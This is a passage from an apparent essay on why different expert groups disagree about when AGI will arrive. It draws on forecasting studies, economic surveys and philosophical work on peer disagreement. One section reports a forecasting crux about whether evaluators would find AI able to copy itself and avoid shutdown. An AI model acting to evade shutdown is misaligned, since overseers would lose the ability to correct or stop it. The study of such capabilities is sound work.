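Furman recalled that, a few years earlier, researchers at a leading lab had shown him how far they expected AI to have come by 2026 and told him that certain jobs would be gone by now. He dismissed both predictions. The researchers turned out to be right about AI's progress, but he thinks he was right about the jobs, since unemployment was 4.1% and total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain) had barely improved.

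It is one man's recollection, but it fits the three steps. The lab's researchers had better evidence about the models and used it well, but they had no special knowledge of how quickly employers change and overestimated that speed.

McCrory largely agreed. He said that, by some academic estimates, an earlier general-purpose technology took about 50 years to spread through the economy, though AI is spreading much faster. He saw somewhat stronger productivity growth in industries that use AI heavily. In about half of American jobs, people use Claude for around a quarter of the tasks, but it doesn't fully automate any type of job. Large companies also have to make their data available to a model before it can help much. When Furman raised the J-curve, he offered himself as an example. He had produced 900,000 lines of code in six months and little else, but he expected the code to make him more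 productive for life.

McCrory estimated that current models, as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity if the gains spread through the economy over ten years. That would be a big change for the US, where the Congressional Budget Office expects long-run growth of 1.7%. Furman thought that tasks AI can't yet do might limit the total, but that a gain of this size would still force official forecasters to reconsider their forecasts.

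McCrory has usage data that Furman lacks. He is also paid by the company that sells the product, but his conclusions don't simply follow the company's line. In July he published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, notes that this fits poorly with the 2025 warning by McCrory's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. McCrory and Furman were closer to each other on adoption than either was to Amodei, which suggests that training matters more than employer for this step.

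### Whether economists anchor on past growth

Critics say that economists look at a century and a half of growth at about 2% a year and can't imagine anything else. Karger and colleagues concede that their respondents may have anchored too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. One superforecaster in their sample, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagreed strongly with the others, giving rapid progress a 49% chance and predicting median growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the same writer objects that even Jones's fastest scenario reaches only 13% growth by 2040, because Jones dates automation too late.

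The weak-link formula gives a way to compare these views. The economists' 3.5% growth under rapid progress is 1.5 points above a 2% trend, which would make output about 35% higher after 20 years than it would have been. With σ = ½, AI could achieve that by making about a quarter of tasks free. Growth of 32% a year for 20 years would multiply output by more than 250, which would require AI to take over more than 99% of tasks.

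Both figures are hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030. The dissenter's figure requires almost no weak links to remain in care work, construction, law or anywhere else. The economists' figure requires firms to leave most of AI's abilities unused for two decades, or people to spend the gains on things that only other people can provide. The economists' forecast that generative AI will assist with 62% of working hours by 2050 in that scenario makes a quarter look low, though assisting with a task is much less than taking it over. The charge of anchoring seems at least partly right for growth after rapid progress.

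Economists reply that the past is evidence about mechanisms. Growth stayed near 2% while electricity, engines and computers automated a lot of work, and weak links would explain why. Their models also allow for explosive growth. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including Furman, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. Axios later reported nearly 2,000 signatories.

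This reply answers the claim that economists lack imagination better than the claim that their numbers are too low. Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation in their simulations from history, so their forecast would be wrong if a technology automated tasks much faster than any before it, even though their theory could still be right.

This kind of anchoring introduces little error into an AGI date that depends only on what a commercially available system can do. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that Jones readily accepts that capabilities have grown very rapidly and will keep doing so. An economist can consistently expect AGI in 2032 and 2.5% growth in 2035, so nobody can infer the AGI date from the growth forecast alone.

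## Tests that separate a gap in evidence from a gap in reasoning

When an economist and a lab researcher give different dates for AGI, one may have evidence the other lacks, or they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Ana and Ben, who disagree about how to split a restaurant bill, can find out which is true of them in three ways. Ana can turn over the bill, so that both have seen the late drinks, and check whether they now agree. She can ask Ben what everyone would owe without the late drinks, and if he says $43, his arithmetic matches hers. Or they can compare their working to see whether both added the same tip and divided by five.

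Researchers have tried all three methods on people who disagree about AI. Sharing the evidence is the most direct, but people may converge out of politeness. If they still disagree, it is hard to tell bad reasoning from a different starting assumption. Asking about a hypothetical result works even when a company won't release the real one, as long as people can predict how they would react to it. Comparing each step of their reasoning can show where two groups start to disagree, but only if someone has measured that step.

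### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Superforecasters and experts had disagreed about this in the institute's 2022 tournament without persuading each other much, and the project was a chance to try again. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

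For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall was partly a response to events outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

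Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they don't seem to have misunderstood each other. They nearly met Lackey's condition of full disclosure and still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. But they had shared reading for only two months after years of reading separately, so even at the end they may not have had quite the same evidence.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement about 2100 therefore did not come from different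 expectations about what would happen by 2030.

Good cruxes are rare because a crux narrows a gap, on average, only when the two sides expect different answers to it. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% thinks there is a 50% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities, and would move to 30% if they do and 20% if they don't. A sceptic at 1% thinks the chance is only 10%, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. Their gap is now 24 points, and would be 24.5 after a finding and 19.5 without one. If the true chance of a finding is 30%, the gap would average 21 points. But if both had put the chance at 30%, each one's average later forecast would equal their present one, and the gap would stay at 24 points on average. AGI forecasters are better placed to find such cruxes, because they disagree a good deal about the next few years.

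At the end of the study, the sides still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on more general assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. It isn't obvious that more data would show either starting point to be mistaken.

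Only part of this applies to AGI timelines. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So the two groups hardly disagreed about whether such AI would arrive this century, and their dispute about risk was largely about what would happen afterwards. These figures don't show whether they agreed about the 2030s, a period for which the four groups' AGI forecasts differ widely. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450, but that question is about AI's power as well as its ability.

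The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly is more relevant, because anyone who holds it will also tend to give late dates for AGI. Eight weeks of argument did little to reduce the disagreement about risk, so argument alone may not resolve one about dates. However, the institute picked these participants because they disagreed strongly. A typical superforecaster and a typical expert would have started closer together, and might have ended closer too.

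### Forecasts that assume the same result

Labs rarely let outsiders read their data, but researchers can ask people to suppose what it might show. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study of this kind with eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, and then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability by 2027.

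The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computation as an old one, and its algorithms can reach the same performance with half the computation, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold speed-up meant that some two-year period would bring as large a relative increase as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

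The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then assumed that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. This suggests that they disagreed mainly about how good AI would become at research, and much less about what would follow if it became that good.

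The superforecasters' answers also limit how likely they could have thought the month-long result was. The chance of a speed-up must be at least the chance of the result multiplied by the chance of a speed-up given the result. A forecaster who gave both of the superforecasters' medians could therefore have thought the result at most 44% likely (0.08 ÷ 0.18). The specialists' answers are more puzzling. A specialist who gave both of their group's medians and thought the result 30% likely would put the chance of a speed-up at 20.5% if AI achieved the result and 19.8% if it failed. Either many specialists already expected the result, or it would not have changed their forecasts much. With eight people, a median can also hide large changes in opposite directions.

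Other assumptions didn't bring the groups' forecasts closer. One in the pilot was a high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Neither group found this very informative, partly because many participants expected it by 2027 anyway. Another was that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The specialists thought this would make a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Those superforecasters may have doubted the panel's judgement or thought that something other than researchers, such as chips, would limit progress.

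The groups disagreed much more about whether the world would see extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists' median forecast was above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up did not close this gap, although both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions. If an assumption doubles both forecasts, 18% becomes 36% and 0.5% becomes 1%, so the gap grows from 17.5 to 35 percentage points. Two groups that start from very different probabilities can therefore respond to evidence in the same way and still end up further apart.

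They also understood the assumption differently. The specialists generally took a threefold speed-up to mean AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy consumption enormously. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme events anyway. An economist would recognise this as a disagreement about what happens after AI becomes capable, and it need not affect when either group expects AGI.

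METR calls these results only suggestive. The pilot compared superforecasters with eight specialists in AI forecasting, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, and it wasn't designed to represent academic researchers or lab staff. Participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The pilot is still the best evidence so far that a result from a lab could bring superforecasters' views closer to those of people who expect fast progress.

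AI may soon meet the pilot's condition about month-long projects. A month of full-time work is about 165 hours, roughly six times the 27-hour time horizon that METR measured in November 2026. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 165 hours around September 2027. AI will probably meet the condition later than that, because the time horizon measures success at half of a set of checkable tasks, which is easier than beating researchers at open-ended projects. If AI does meet it, we will learn whether superforecasters change their minds as much as they predicted, which people don't always do.

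### From AI's abilities to jobs and growth

The third method, comparing each side's reasoning, needs a study that asks people how they reached their conclusions as well as what they concluded. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) did this for AI's effect on the economy in *The AI expectations gap*, putting mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. Peter McCrory of Anthropic and the economist Charles Jones co-wrote the study with them. US adults aren't one of the four groups, so the results can't show how lab staff compare with academics, economists or superforecasters.

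One set of questions was about when AI would be technically able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, but very different expectations for 2030.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
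| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Median growth in US output in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The figures of 39% and 91% are shares of people, not probabilities, and can make a moderate difference in expected dates look enormous. Suppose each group's expected dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. Those shares could then arise if the typical adult's date were only about three years later than the typical employee's. If opinions are more spread out, the typical dates must be further apart to produce the same shares.

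The two polls also used different methods. According to 박's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the polling company Morning Consult recruited the adults from an opt-in online panel. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of them answered "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left those people out. If 20% answered "don't know" to the Nobel question, the 39% would be 31% of all the adults who took part. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the questions in September, the adults' figure for a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%, still less than half the employees' figure.

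Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates by putting each respondent's answers into a model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), so the rates are not the respondents' own forecasts. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity but also forces some workers to look for jobs in other occupations. Even in the paper's extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches only 15%. The median employee's answers imply faster growth, enough to double the economy in less than four and a half years.

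Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The connection was about equally strong in each group, and *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the two slopes as nearly identical. According to 박, Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups probably don't have different theories of the labour market, and that they differ because they have had different experiences of what AI can do.

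### Whether experience explains the gap

The similar slopes give this reading some support, but the two groups' lines could still have different intercepts. Suppose that in both groups, each extra ten points of a person's own work that AI could do goes with one extra point of expected unemployment. Employees average 47 points more on own work, so if both groups were on the same line, employees should expect unemployment to be 4.7 points higher than the adults do. If they instead expected it to be ten points higher, or no higher, the two groups would disagree about the labour market despite having identical slopes. A correlation across people also may not reflect a theory, since someone who is generally alarmed by AI might give high answers to both questions.

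The growth figures can't support the reading, because Sacher and colleagues used one model for everybody. Two people who gave the same answers about AI would get the same implied growth rate even if one of them rejected the model. The figures do show which beliefs produce the gap. In the study's breakdown, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed the most.

Economists do disagree with such models. Fortune (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They also dismissed the idea that people could be ten times richer in 15 years, which would require growth of 16.6% a year, slightly less than the median employee's answers imply. Karger and colleagues likewise found that economists expected less growth than AI experts did, even after rapid AI progress. So economists and lab staff may well disagree about economic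 theory, even if staff and the public don't.

For an AGI timeline, the important step comes earlier, between what AI can do now and what it will be able to do in 2030. The groups agreed about the present but disagreed about 2030, and the study doesn't show why. A lab employee may have extra evidence, such as knowing how recently the current abilities appeared or having used an unreleased model. But two people with the same evidence could also disagree because one expects the trend to continue and the other expects it to slow. The groups' similar reasoning about unemployment doesn't help explain the disagreement, because it starts from what they already believe about future AI.

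AI lab employees have learned things about AI from their work that most American workers have not. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Individual employees also produced more after adopting new AI tools, so hiring more productive people does not fully explain the rise in output.

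Not everything in that experience points to an early date. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, agents spent 80% of their time waiting for people to reply. An employee could reasonably conclude from this that limited human attention will slow the company down, or that the next models will need less supervision, and experience alone doesn't settle which is right.

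Experience is also hard to separate from selection, since many employees probably expected rapid progress before they joined. And because jobs differ, a software engineer who says AI could do 75% of her work and a roofer who says it could do 10% of his may both be right. The Nobel question is a better measure of disagreement because everyone was answering about the same thing.

The staff poll covered every department, so it can partly test whether unpublished results explain the early dates. If they do, employees who train models should give earlier dates than those in finance or recruiting, even though all of them chose to join the same company. If the departments agree, a better explanation would be that employees already shared these beliefs when they were hired or picked them up from the company's culture. A difference between departments would not prove that unpublished results are the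 cause, because people who train models may have expected AGI sooner to begin with.

### A test of all four groups

A proper comparison would apply the three methods together to superforecasters, lab staff, academic researchers and economists. It could start with a random sample of about 100 people from each group. The lab staff should come from several companies, and those who see training results should be counted separately from those who don't. The academics should not hold jobs at labs. Everyone would use the same definition of AGI, make the same assumption about deliberate slowdowns, and answer in the same weeks.

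Participants would first estimate the chance of some result that bears on AGI, such as AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects by the end of 2027. They would then give the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if that happens, and the chance if it doesn't. Researchers could use these three numbers to separate disagreement about whether the result will happen from disagreement about what it would mean for AGI.

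| Illustrative forecaster | Chance of the result | AGI by 2030 if it happens | AGI by 2030 if it doesn't | AGI by 2030 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Lab researcher | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |

These two forecasts are 38 points apart. If the economist accepted the researcher's 80% probability for the result and changed nothing else, the economist's overall forecast would rise from 12% to 33%, closing 21 points of the gap. If the economist instead accepted the researcher's two conditional forecasts first, it would rise only to 20%, and the remaining 30 points would come from the disagreement about the result. So 21 to 30 of the 38 points come from different expectations about the result, depending on which change is made first, and the rest come from different views of what the result would mean for AGI.

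Next, the organisers would share real evidence. An independent evaluator could get access to unpublished data from the labs, much as METR did with Anthropic's, and compile it in a folder. Participants would sign confidentiality agreements before reading it. Superforecasters would add a folder of comparable cases and base rates, academics one on technical obstacles, and economists one on chips and research productivity. Without these additional folders, the study would not test whether lab staff also lack evidence that the other groups have.

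A separate coin toss for each folder would decide whether a given person reads it. Readers and non-readers would live through the same news, so if economists who read the lab data ended up at an average of 33% and the others stayed at 12%, the folder would account for the difference. The adversarial collaboration had no control group, so nobody could measure how much of the concerned group's movement came from the arguments and how much from the news.

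With 100 people in each group, about 50 would read any given folder. If forecasts within a group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the average forecasts of readers and non-readers would have a standard error of 5 points. The study would probably detect a 15-point effect but would often miss a 5-point one. It would be much larger than the 18-person pilot but much smaller than Anthropic's staff poll.

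If the groups still disagree after reading the same folders of evidence, the gap could reflect different reasoning, different starting assumptions, or experience that written evidence can't convey. The organisers could test whether experience matters by letting some participants work with an unreleased model for a few weeks. They should also ask all participants why they did or didn't change their minds, since superforecasters who read about a research result may not believe it.

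If the labs refuse to take part, only the conditional forecasts will be possible. Either way, participants should forecast several results due within a year, such as time horizons and the scores of new models. All four groups could read the same folders and agree on the wrong date, so the organisers need these results to check whether people who changed their minds became more accurate.

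## When one group has better evidence and another reasons better

Nobody has yet run such a test on all four groups, so an outsider still has to compare groups with different strengths. Lab staff see results that superforecasters don't, and superforecasters have a record of good judgement that most lab staff lack. Lab staff are like Ben, who was tipsy but saw the back of the bill, and superforecasters are like Ana, who was sober but didn't see it.

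### Why strict peers are rare

Some philosophers argue that we should suspend judgement whenever we find that a peer disagrees with us. If they are right, and we often disagree with peers about politics, religion and other things we care about, we should suspend judgement about most of these subjects. Much of the debate has been over whether disagreement with a peer requires suspending judgement. King instead argues that we hardly ever disagree with people we can recognise as peers.

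King defines recognised peers as people who have the same evidence, respond to it equally reliably, and have good reason to think both are true. He imagines two philosophers, Peter and David, who disagree about free will and want to be sure they have the same evidence, so they read the same books, go to the same conferences and log the hours they spend thinking. Hardly anyone takes that much trouble, and even Peter and David have different evidence if intuitions count as evidence. Equal reliability is also hard to establish, because reliability can depend on logical skill, carefulness and background beliefs, and track records are hard to get.

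AGI forecasters fall much further short of this standard than Peter and David do, especially when some of them can't say what they have seen because it is confidential.

King answers the objection that the standard is too strict by arguing that many disputants are nowhere near equal even by ordinary standards, and that a looser standard weakens the case for giving way. In his example, two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence except one clue, which only Holmes has and which proves the defendant guilty. They might be peers in a loose sense, but Holmes has no reason to doubt his verdict. An unpublished training result could be a similar clue for a forecast of next year, though much of what METR saw at Anthropic was far less conclusive.

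Sherman (2015), in *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness*, replies that King's argument depends on requiring peers to have the same evidence rather than equally good evidence, like that of Christensen's two pollsters. Sherman calls their dispute largely semantic, because King also thinks that disagreement matters among people who are not strict peers. King says the trouble in most real disputes is that we can't tell whether our own evidence and judgement are better than the other person's. He finds it plausible that we can't rationally keep a disputed belief if we have no reason to think we are better placed. If he is right, AGI forecasters aren't entitled to ignore each other just because peers are rare.

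### When nobody can tell who is better placed

Sherman uses the term "unconfirmed peer" for someone we can neither identify as a peer nor rule out as one. Many AGI forecasters are unconfirmed peers to each other. Suppose an economist who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 meets a lab researcher who gives it 60%. She can't tell whether he is her peer because she doesn't know what evidence he has seen or how well he forecasts.

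She could stay near 10%, trusting herself until she has reason to think he is as good a judge. Or she could presume he is a peer and move to about 35%. Sherman objects that both policies rely on information she doesn't have. A third option is to hold a range of probabilities, which philosophers call a "mushy" credence. If the least flattering view of him that she finds plausible would move her to 12%, and the most flattering would move her to 50%, her credence covers everything from 12% to 50%. Sherman thinks this may be the ideal response in theory, but looks for another because philosophers dispute whether such ranges make sense.

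Sherman's own proposal, the "Earn-a-Spine View", is that the economist should ask whether she thinks one of them is more likely to be right and, if so, why. If she can name an advantage and has good reason to believe in it, she may give the two opinions unequal weight. Otherwise she should treat him as a peer.

This rule prevents what philosophers call bootstrapping. Suppose that whenever they disagreed about a yes-or-no question, she assumed without reason that she was 70% likely to be right. After 100 disagreements she would believe that he had been wrong about 70 times and that she was a much better forecaster, although nobody had checked any of the answers.

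Sherman also limits which advantages someone can cite for favoring her own view in a disagreement. Suppose an economist and a lab employee disagree about AGI timelines. She can't cite a failing that he has just as much reason to suspect in her, so she can't object that lab staff only talk to each other if economists also mostly talk to economists. She also can't cite the papers she has read since they last spoke if he has probably learned as much in that time. If he denies that she has some advantage, or that it is an advantage at all, she has to defend it on grounds he would accept.

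Outsiders can follow the same rule by naming the advantage that puts one group ahead. For example, lab staff know how unreleased models perform, which is a good reason to favour them on what AI will do next year. Saying that superforecasters are sensible people doesn't justify favouring them, because it doesn't explain why they would be right about AGI more often than other sensible people.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, compares two principles for cases where it is unclear how well placed someone is to judge. The first requires us to move towards a dissenter unless we have independent reason to think we are better placed. The second requires us to move only as far as we have independent reason to think the dissenter is well placed. Christensen prefers the second, because the first would require us to move towards a crank who disputes nearly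 everything we believe, leaving us no undisputed reason to think we are better placed. Under the second principle, an anonymous account predicting AGI in 2027 deserves little weight, even if nobody can show that its owner is a bad forecaster. It is also unclear how well superforecasters can judge questions decades away, but they deserve more weight because they have at least shown skill on shorter-range questions.

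Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that even if two people met the strict conditions, they shouldn't be confident that they did, because cognitive biases distort people's judgments of their own and others' abilities. For instance, someone impressed by a founder's company may assume without evidence that the founder is also good at forecasting.

### How opposite advantages cancel

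Two people can be equally reliable overall despite different strengths. King gives the example of Scott, who is better at logic, and Tim, who is better at reading instruments. A simple model shows how this could work for AGI forecasts. Suppose a forecast of the year AGI arrives can be wrong because the forecaster's evidence is incomplete or misleading, and because they reason badly from it. If the two errors are independent and each averages zero, their squares add up:

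expected squared error = (standard deviation of evidence error)² + (standard deviation of reasoning error)²

The numbers here and in the rest of this section are illustrative.

| Forecaster | Evidence error | Reasoning error | Sum of squares | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researcher | 3 years | 5 years | 9 + 25 = 34 | 5.8 years |
| Superforecaster | 5 years | 3 years | 25 + 9 = 34 | 5.8 years |

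The two groups fail both of Kelly's conditions, but they can pass Elga's test, because if their errors follow the same bell curve, each group is equally likely to be closer to the true date.

Equal squared error doesn't guarantee this. A forecaster who is exactly right nine times out of ten and 18.4 years off the other time has an expected squared error of about 34, as does one who is always 5.8 years off. But the first forecaster would be closer to the truth in nine cases out of ten.

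An outsider might as well treat the researcher and the superforecaster as peers if their typical errors differ only slightly. If the researcher's reasoning error were six years instead of five, her typical error would be 6.7 years, and the superforecaster would be closer about 54% of the time. Detecting that advantage would take roughly a thousand scored disagreements.

This kind of parity would end if either forecaster acquired the other's strength. If the lab published all its data, the superforecaster's evidence error might fall from five years to three. The superforecaster's typical error would then be 4.2 years, and their forecast would be closer than the researcher's about 60% of the time. If the researcher learned to reason as well as the superforecaster while the data stayed secret, her forecast would be closer about 60% of the time.

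The two errors may not be independent, because someone who sees exciting results first may also judge them less objectively. If the researcher's errors had a correlation of 0.5, her expected squared error would rise from 34 to 49 and her typical error to seven years, so her access to evidence would be worth less than it seems.

### A bias that a whole group shares

So far the model has assumed that people are as likely to be too early as too late. But recruitment and share ownership may push most lab staff towards early dates, while a culture of scepticism may push most academics towards late ones. Suppose that every lab researcher is like the one in the table except that they all also lean four years too early. Averaging their forecasts reduces their individual errors but leaves the shared bias untouched:

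expected squared error of the average = 4² + 34 ÷ number of forecasters

| Number of forecasters averaged | Typical error with the shared bias | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 100 | 4.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 10,000 | 4.0 years | 0.06 years |

The average of three unbiased forecasters, with a typical error of 3.4 years, would be more accurate than the average of any number of biased ones.

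A bias of this size is easy to miss when comparing individuals. A single unbiased forecaster would be closer to the true date than a single biased one only about 57% of the time. But the average of 100 unbiased forecasters would be closer than the average of 100 biased ones almost every time. Two groups can therefore be near-peers when we compare their typical members but far from peers when we compare the central forecasts a survey reports.

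Every real group probably has some shared bias. If superforecasters all tended to expect too little change, and this made their dates four years too late, the two groups' averages would be equally wrong in opposite directions. To correct a bias, you need to know its size as well as its direction. Someone who adds eight years to a forecast that is four years too early makes it four years too late.

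### Peers on part of a question

King notes that a golfer's caddy may have a lower IQ than the golfer but be better at reading short putts, which makes the caddy the golfer's superior on whether a particular short putt will break to the left. An AGI forecast combines several narrower questions, and a group could likewise be superior on one and inferior on another. The table lists what would put each group ahead on each question.

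| Part of the forecast | Lab staff, if… | Superforecasters, if… | Academic researchers, if… | Economists, if… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability | unreleased models are far ahead of public ones | others take test scores at face value | independent tests reveal failures that labs miss | data from workplaces show what AI can really do |
| Near-term trend | early training results predict the next models | careful extrapolation beats inside stories | current methods are about to reach their limits | revenue and chip supply set the pace |
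| Research acceleration | internal data show how much AI contributes | reported speed-ups usually shrink on inspection | choosing research directions is hard to automate | computing power holds research back |
| Long-run obstacles | labs' research plans already contain the missing methods | past technologies are a good guide | AGI needs an idea that current products don't use | new ideas get harder to find |
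| Adoption | customers' usage predicts wider use | laws and politics decide the pace | field studies show which work people won't accept from AI | firms have to reorganise before they benefit |

Several conditions in the same row may be true, so each part need not have a single best group. On research acceleration, for example, labs have the data and economists have models of how researchers and chips combine, so their advantages can cancel out. The last part matters only if the definition of AGI requires people to use the system.

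Two forecasters can also be equally accurate overall when each is better at a different part of the forecast. Suppose a lab researcher's AGI date has a typical error of one year from misjudging the next few years and eight years from misjudging later obstacles, while an academic's errors are four and seven years. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add up to 65 for both people, so each has a typical total error of about 8.1 years.

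The researcher would still be closer on the near-term part about 84% of the time, while the academic would be closer on the long-run part only about 54% of the time. The academic's slight lead offsets the researcher's large one because errors about distant obstacles are much bigger. The two are therefore peers on the date of AGI, but someone who only wants to know what AI will do by 2028 should prefer the researcher.

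### Demoting people for their dates

Suppose a lab researcher expects AGI in 2029 and an economist expects it in 2060. The researcher thinks 2060 is absurdly late, concludes that the economist doesn't understand AI, and ignores her forecast. The economist could dismiss his forecast as absurdly early in the same way. Each would be using the disputed date to show that the other is a poor judge of it.

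Under Christensen's rule of independence, a researcher judging an economist's reliability must set aside both his own date for AGI and the reasoning behind it. If he reached 2029 by extending a graph of time horizons, he can't count the economist's refusal to extend it against her. He can still point to gaps in her evidence or a poor track record.

Past forecasting scores can be less independent of the dispute over AGI timelines than they look. In 2022, superforecasters gave low probabilities to several AI test results that soon happened. Those misses are undisputed, but concluding that superforecasters are also wrong about AGI requires assuming that the results are evidence about general intelligence, which many people who expect AGI late deny. The misses are therefore stronger evidence about superforecasters' future predictions of test scores than about their AGI dates.

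The number of disagreements can also be evidence. Christensen imagines a world in which 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are almost always wrong. If my almanac and a stranger's differ about one fact, either could be mistaken, but if they differ about 17 facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly from the bad 1%. If I have independent reason to trust my publisher, I can conclude that the bad almanac is the stranger's, without assuming that mine was right about any of the 17.

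This argument works less well for AGI. The 17 facts have to be largely independent, but someone who doubts that bigger models will keep improving may disagree with another forecaster on a dozen questions for that one reason. Even if the disagreements were independent, an outsider would need some other reason to trust one forecaster over the other.

Elga thought that people in deep disputes often have no independent view of each other's competence. In his example, as Christensen and Sherman describe it, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related moral, religious and factual questions. Elga says that if Ann sets all of those questions aside, there is no fact of the matter about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer and needn't give her view equal weight. On this view, AGI forecasters who also disagree about scaling, benchmarks and research acceleration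 could ignore each other too.

Sherman objects that being unable to tell who is better placed doesn't entitle Ann to stay confident. Christensen points out that Ann still knows a good deal about Beth, including that she is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also thinks the pressure to compromise should fade gradually as a dispute widens, whereas on Elga's account it would vanish once there was no longer a fact about Ann's opinion. AGI disputes seem less tangled than the one about abortion because some related questions are answered within a year. A researcher and an economist who disagree about everything else can still check whose forecasts of time horizons were closer.

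### Objections to the independence rule

Kelly objects that rules like this make people throw away good evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One peer correctly says 20%, the other wrongly says 80%, and both move to 50%. The evidence itself then seems to count for nothing. Christensen replies that the peer who was right has to allow for the chance that she made the mistake, but a third person who reads the evidence correctly should end up below 50%. An outsider can therefore study both the public evidence on AGI and the forecasts, as long as they don't use their own conclusion to grade the forecasters.

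Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that the rule is false as stated. In Lord's example, you have moved into a flat where someone called Adams used to live, and Adams's mail keeps arriving. Priscilla, who sorts mail at the post office, believes that Adams still lives there. You know that she is wrong because you live there with one flatmate, who isn't Adams. The rule lets you dismiss her belief because you have more evidence, but it doesn't let you cite the evidence itself. Lord finds this restriction bizarre. Simpson likewise thinks a juror may stand firm if they know that only they have a crucial piece of evidence. By the same reasoning, a lab researcher could cite an unpublished result to explain why an academic's date is too late.

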